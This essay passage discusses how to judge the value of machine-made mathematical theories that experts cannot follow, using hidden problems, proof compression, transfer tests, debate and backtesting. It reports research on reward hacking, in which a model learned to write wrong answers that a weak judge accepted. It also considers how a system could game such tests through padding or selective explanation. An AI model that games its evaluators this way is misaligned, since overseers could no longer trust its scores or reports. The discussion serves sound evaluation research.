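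A more promising candidate is the work that a theory saves. Klainerman observes that people calculate slowly and make up for it by thinking in terms of principles and structures. The arithmetic of remainders suggests that such structures help fast calculators too. A computer can quickly check whether 1,000,003 is a sum of two squares by trying about a thousand possibilities for one of the squares. For a number with 100 digits, the same search would involve up to 10⁵⁰ possibilities, too many for any machine. But if the number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, which we can tell from its last two digits, it cannot be a sum of two squares.

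The rule about remainders therefore matters to any reasoner, human or machine, that has limited time and works with sums of two squares. How much work the rule saves depends on how often those sums come up, and a machine that built a theory for its own use might spend its time on questions no person has ever asked.

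## Which tests could rank a theory that experts cannot judge?

If a theory answers only questions that came from the machine that built it, outsiders can check its proofs but have little else to judge it by. A fair test would use tasks from another source and give a result that people can understand without following the theory. Nobody seems to have ranked a machine-made theory this way, but researchers have tried parts of several such tests on theorem provers, debates between AI models and old scientific papers.

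### What counts as a discovery?

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics by itself:

1. It works in a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
5. It proposes new definitions.
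6. It selects a few of its proposals as discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection, though not necessarily in words.
8. It can produce a research programme as well as single proofs.
9. Independent criteria, including human evaluation, support its choice of discoveries.
10. When it runs in a closed loop, every round produces new discoveries.

A system could meet nearly all of these criteria with a worthless theory. It could satisfy the seventh by ranking its theorems with its own score, so ruling out such a theory depends mostly on the ninth criterion. Barkeshli and colleagues also had three AI models rate five existing systems against the list. One model answered yes, one no and one partly when asked whether Graffiti can tell a new theorem from an old one.

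He (2025), in *Mathematics*, describes a shorter standard called the Birch test. To pass, a discovery must be automatic (no human chooses the data, the literature or the algorithm), interpretable (it means something to a human expert) and non-trivial (it matters to the scientific community). In He's view, nothing had passed by 2025, though a few results had come close. The Birch test can't rank theories that experts can't judge, because the second condition rules out anything experts can't follow, and we can apply the third only if we can already recognise importance.

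The organisers of First Proof have not addressed this problem so far. *First Proof* (2026), their first report, divides research into choosing questions, developing theories and finding answers, and covers only the last. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues still had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

### Questions that other people kept hidden

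Mathematicians could write down problems they care about and keep them secret until a system has published the final version of its theory. If the theory then helps solve them, it is useful for something its maker didn't choose, and we can see this without understanding the theory.

First Proof already has a procedure for keeping problems secret. For the second batch, contributors could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless the provider kept no record. The contributors then gave several models up to 30 minutes on each candidate problem. The project dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference that quickly led to the answer.

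First Proof tests AI systems rather than theories. A solved problem is evidence for a theory only if the same solver fails without the theory, and ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in October without anyone supplying a new one. If its makers had added a thousand pages of worthless definitions, it might still have solved nine, and they could have credited the definitions.

Hidden problems also take a lot of work, because each set can be used only once and somebody has to referee the answers. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a less laborious alternative, a collection of 113 problems, most of them unsolved, whose answers a program can check. Many require an exact formula for a number that people can only calculate approximately. The solver is given at most five significant figures, while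 the checker usually compares twenty. A wrong formula that fits the first five digits has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of matching the other fifteen. Two OpenAI models found three new solutions each.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest drawing problems at random from a large class, such as equations to solve in whole numbers, and checking whether a system improves over time. The problems would never run out. But a system could do well by collecting thousands of small tricks for that class, and people would still have to choose the class.

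### Shorter proofs in distant fields

We can also see whether a theory shortens proofs that already exist. Barkeshli and colleagues borrow a formula for this from research on libraries of computer programs. If P is a collection of proofs and A is the new theory, the theory's utility is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten with A)

If a theory adds 20,000 lines to a library but lets the original 1,000,000 lines be rewritten in 950,000, its utility is the net saving of 30,000 lines. Any reasoner with limited time benefits from shorter arguments, so this score depends less on human taste than a referee's opinion does.

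The proofs should come from fields the theory was not built for. A system that has studied a thousand proofs in graph theory can collect their common steps and call the result a theory, which will shorten those thousand proofs. It would be much harder to shorten proofs in analysis this way. The proofs should also predate the theory, so that nobody can add long ones for it to shorten.

Even then, the formula can credit a theory with savings that come only from rewriting proofs. AI systems can shorten proofs enormously this way, as they did with the Riemann proof. Suppose the same system, with the same computing budget but without the theory, reduces the library to 955,000 lines. The theory itself then saved only 5,000 lines and took 20,000 to state, so its real contribution is −15,000 lines.

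A theory could also include a program that searches for proofs. Each old proof would then shrink to a one-line command that runs the program, even though the underlying argument would be as long as before. We would therefore have to measure the full proof that the program produces. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) describes measures that could help with a related problem. With further work, they might detect lemmas that merely restate the goal, or show whether AI results are new theorems proved by old techniques.

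There seems to be no published trial of this test on a whole mathematical theory.

### Does the theory help a second AI?

Some theories make new proofs possible instead of shortening old ones. We can test for this by giving the theory to a second AI system and counting the problems the system solves.

Suppose three copies of the same solver get the same 1,000 problems and the same computing budget, which includes the time they spend reading. The first gets no theory. The second gets a correct but dull theory from the same field, as long as the new one and made up of special cases like those in Yates's endless list of squares. The third gets the new theory.

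| Problems | Solved with no theory | Solved with the dull theory | Solved with the new theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from the theory's own field | 60 | 58 | 110 |
| 800 from other fields | 240 | 232 | 250 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 290 | 360 |

The dull theory slightly lowers the score because reading it takes time, so the fair comparison is between the two solvers that had something to read. The solver with the new theory solves 70 more problems than the solver with the dull one, but 52 of those are in the new theory's own field. On 800 problems of this difficulty, two equally good solvers could easily differ by the other 18 through luck, so we couldn't say that the theory helps anywhere else.

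The dull theory controls for the effect of having more to read, but the new theory might contain general advice, such as to try small cases first, that would help on any problem. Examiners could remove this advice by keeping only the definitions, theorems and proofs. The theory might also contain answers to problems its maker expected, which is a reason to keep the problems secret and limit the theory's length. If the second AI is a copy of the one that wrote the theory, it may already know ideas that the text doesn't explain, so the solvers should come from several companies.

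Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with a similar control in *ProofEvolve*. A language model built a library of 5,546 proofs it had found itself, then attempted 744 other competition-style theorems. It proved 49.5% of them without the library, 53.4% when shown eight relevant proofs for each theorem, and 49.6% when shown eight random proofs from the same library. The improvement therefore came from the content of the proofs and not just from having more text. Over three runs, the relevant proofs led to 351 successes where the model had failed without them. In 322 of these, the new proof did not copy any of the proofs shown word for word.

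*DreamProver* (2026) found far more reuse than Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found in LEGO-Prover. On average, 58% of the lemmas its system learned from training problems were useful on test problems, and they contributed to 71% of the proofs it found there. In both experiments, the library came from problems much like the test problems. The results show that we can measure transfer, but not that a large gain indicates an important theory.

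The result also depends on the solver. A weak solver may be unable to learn a difficult theory, and a very strong one may work out the useful parts without reading it. The ranking could therefore change with every new model used as the solver, though using several solvers of different strengths would make it more stable. This still looks like the most promising test for a theory that nobody can follow, because people only have to understand the list of solved problems.

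### Results outside mathematics

A medical scanner works or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of the mathematics behind it. If engineers who use a theory build better scanners than equally well-funded engineers who don't, the theory is worth something, even if experts can't follow it. Physicists have long relied on mathematics that lacked firm foundations. For example, the theory underlying the standard model of particle physics agrees with experiment extremely well but still has no precise definition.

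People can easily give a theory too much credit for a practical success. A company might spend ten times as much computing power on the scanner as its rivals and then attribute the result to its new mathematics. A theory with enough adjustable constants can also fit any data. For example, a polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, so it can pass exactly through any ten measurements taken at different times, but it may predict the eleventh badly. The theory should therefore predict measurements that nobody has made yet, and a second team should attempt the same task without the theory.

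Practical success also takes a long time, as Euler's theorem and the Radon transform show, and many good theories may never have any. This test can therefore raise a theory's rank but shouldn't lower it. No one appears to have run a controlled version of the test with a machine-made theory.

### Explaining the parts

Experts who can't follow a whole theory may still be able to follow simplified pieces of it. If they find those pieces valuable, the rest may be valuable too. One prediction is that mathematicians could become "priests to oracles" who interpret AI results for everybody else.

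The examiners should choose at random which pieces the system explains. Otherwise, it could explain only its few good ideas and leave thousands of pages of rubbish unexplained. Suppose the examiners pick 20 lemmas from a theory with 1,000, and experts find all 20 worthwhile. If fewer than 86% of the theory's lemmas were worthwhile, this would happen less than 5% of the time.

But a theory's importance may be concentrated in one place. In the Riemann proof, nearly all the difficulty is in a single estimate. If one of the 1,000 lemmas contains the crucial idea, a random sample of 20 will miss it 98% of the time. A sample can show that a theory isn't mostly padding, but not that it contains anything great. The examiners could add to the sample the lemmas that the rest of the theory uses most, although a system could arrange which ones those are.

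An explanation can also be pleasant to read without being faithful to the theory. Examiners could test for this by asking experts who have read the explanation to predict which of 40 unfamiliar statements in the theory are true. The experts would get about 20 right by guessing, and should do better if they had understood something.

None of this is easy with current AI proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites mathematicians' complaints that they are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. The many accounts of the Riemann proof are the closest thing to a trial so far, but they can't show whether understanding the parts helps anyone judge the whole, because everyone already accepted that the theorem was important.

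### Debates between AI models

When judges can't assess a theory alone, AI systems could debate it in front of them, because a flaw is easier to spot once somebody points to it. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If the values differ, the disagreement began in the first half. Otherwise, it began in the second. Repeating this on the remaining half leaves a single step after about 20 questions, which the judge can check by hand.

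*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, a limited judge could use debate to certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the paper objects that research on debate has neglected whether a model learns to answer the right question. This objection is especially serious for importance, because nobody can write down the right question exactly.

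The newest debate experiments have mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before they read a debate to 57.6% afterwards, which is still not far above guessing. In a version with weighted voting, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A single adviser who argued for one side didn't help. AI judges mostly gained little from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance.

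Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When the question is whether a theory is important, we don't know whether the critic is better than the judge, and a judge can't check a claim that a definition will be useful in thirty years.

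Debate can also make a judge harder to fool during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the accuracy lasted through much more training. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%. But when the critic had no word limit, its criticisms kept getting longer and it won almost every time, even against correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections.

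All three experiments compared the verdicts with correct answers, which don't exist for importance. Debate may still help expose worthless theories. If a critic says that an impressive-looking theorem follows from a known one in three lines, it can write out those lines and Lean can check them. A defender has no equally short way to prove that a theory is important, so debate will probably be better at rejecting theories than at ranking those that survive.

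### Letting the past grade the judge

Backtesting checks a judge on theories whose later importance we already know, such as Grassmann's. We could give his book and others from the 1840s to a judge limited to the mathematics of 1844, and see which ones it picks as important. If it picked the theories that later mattered, we would have some reason to trust it with theories whose future we don't know. Gangloff's dated forecasts of curated theorems were a modest version of this test.

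Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tried backtesting in astronomy. Several methods produced research questions from papers published up to the end of 2020, and an AI judge compared the questions with papers from the following years. Later papers engaged with 96% of the questions that a language model wrote when simply asked to, but also with 73% of questions made by filling in random templates, so engagement is a weak test. A stricter test was whether later papers answered the questions. They answered 39% of those that came from analysing the evidence in the older papers, and 15% of those from the language model alone.

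Even with hindsight, two human raters agreed little about what had happened to a question, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The leading AI models agreed with one another at 0.60, which would have made the ratings look far more reliable than they were.

A bigger difficulty is that the training data of current models already includes the future they are supposed to predict. Any of them would recognise Grassmann's ideas, even with the name removed. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training a model only on mathematics up to a certain date, and researchers have built models like this for general text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events, since a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests that later text got in. But such models have little knowledge. In *Chronologic* (2026), Talkie-1930,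 a model trained on old text, scores at most 22.6% on the knowledge questions, compared with 98.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model that weak probably couldn't follow Grassmann's work, so we would learn nothing from its failure to pick him.

A judge can also learn from recent papers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict which of two papers would get more citations also did well on later papers and on fields it had not seen. Citations are a poor guide to importance in mathematics, though, so a judge of this kind could predict them accurately and still rank theories poorly by importance.

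The safest solution is to wait. Mao has published 200 frozen questions and will score them using papers from 2027 to 2030. Mathematicians could freeze a ranking of machine-made theories in the same way, but they might have to wait decades, and people could choose which theories to study based on the ranking.

### What combining the tests can repair

To trust any of these tests, we have to know that theories with high scores tend to be important. But we only know the importance of theories that people came to understand. For example, we could run the transfer test on Galois's theory, using solvers trained on older mathematics, and see whether it scored higher than forgotten rival theories from the same period. We would then learn only how well the test works on human mathematics.

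Undergraduates could use the tests to rank research theories that they can't follow, and specialists could then judge the ranking. Elasky and colleagues describe related experiments, known as sandwiching, in which non-experts use AI to approximate expert judgement. If the tests worked for schoolchildren, undergraduates and doctoral students in turn, we would have some reason to expect them to work for specialists ranking theories just beyond their own understanding. We still couldn't be sure, because every theory in those trials would be one that some person had learned.

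Using several tests together helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are a million theories, of which 100 are important, and four tests. Each test passes an important theory 70% of the time and a dull one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, 24 important theories and about 100 dull ones will pass all four, so about 19% of the survivors will be important, compared with 0.01% at the start. But the tests will also have rejected 76 of the 100 important theories. And if half of the dull theories that pass the first test pass all the others too, perhaps because the same AI model does the solving and the judging, 50,000 dull theories will survive, and the important ones will be almost impossible to find among them.

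Changing the tests regularly makes it harder for a system to learn the quirks of any one test, but scores from different years are no longer comparable. Even then, a company can train its systems on the general style of the tests, much as students prepare for an exam without knowing the questions.

Examiners can keep some tests out of training. If a system's scores rise on the training tests but not on the hidden ones, it has probably learned to score well without producing better theories. This check works only while nobody uses the hidden tests to make decisions about the systems. If a company develops 50 systems and releases the one with the best hidden score, it has selected on the hidden test too, and one very large scoring error could determine which system it releases.

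None of these precautions helps if all the tests miss the same kind of value. A theory that is valuable only for questions people have never asked would not solve hidden problems, shorten existing proofs or help anyone build a scanner, so combining the tests would only make us wrongly more confident that it was worthless.
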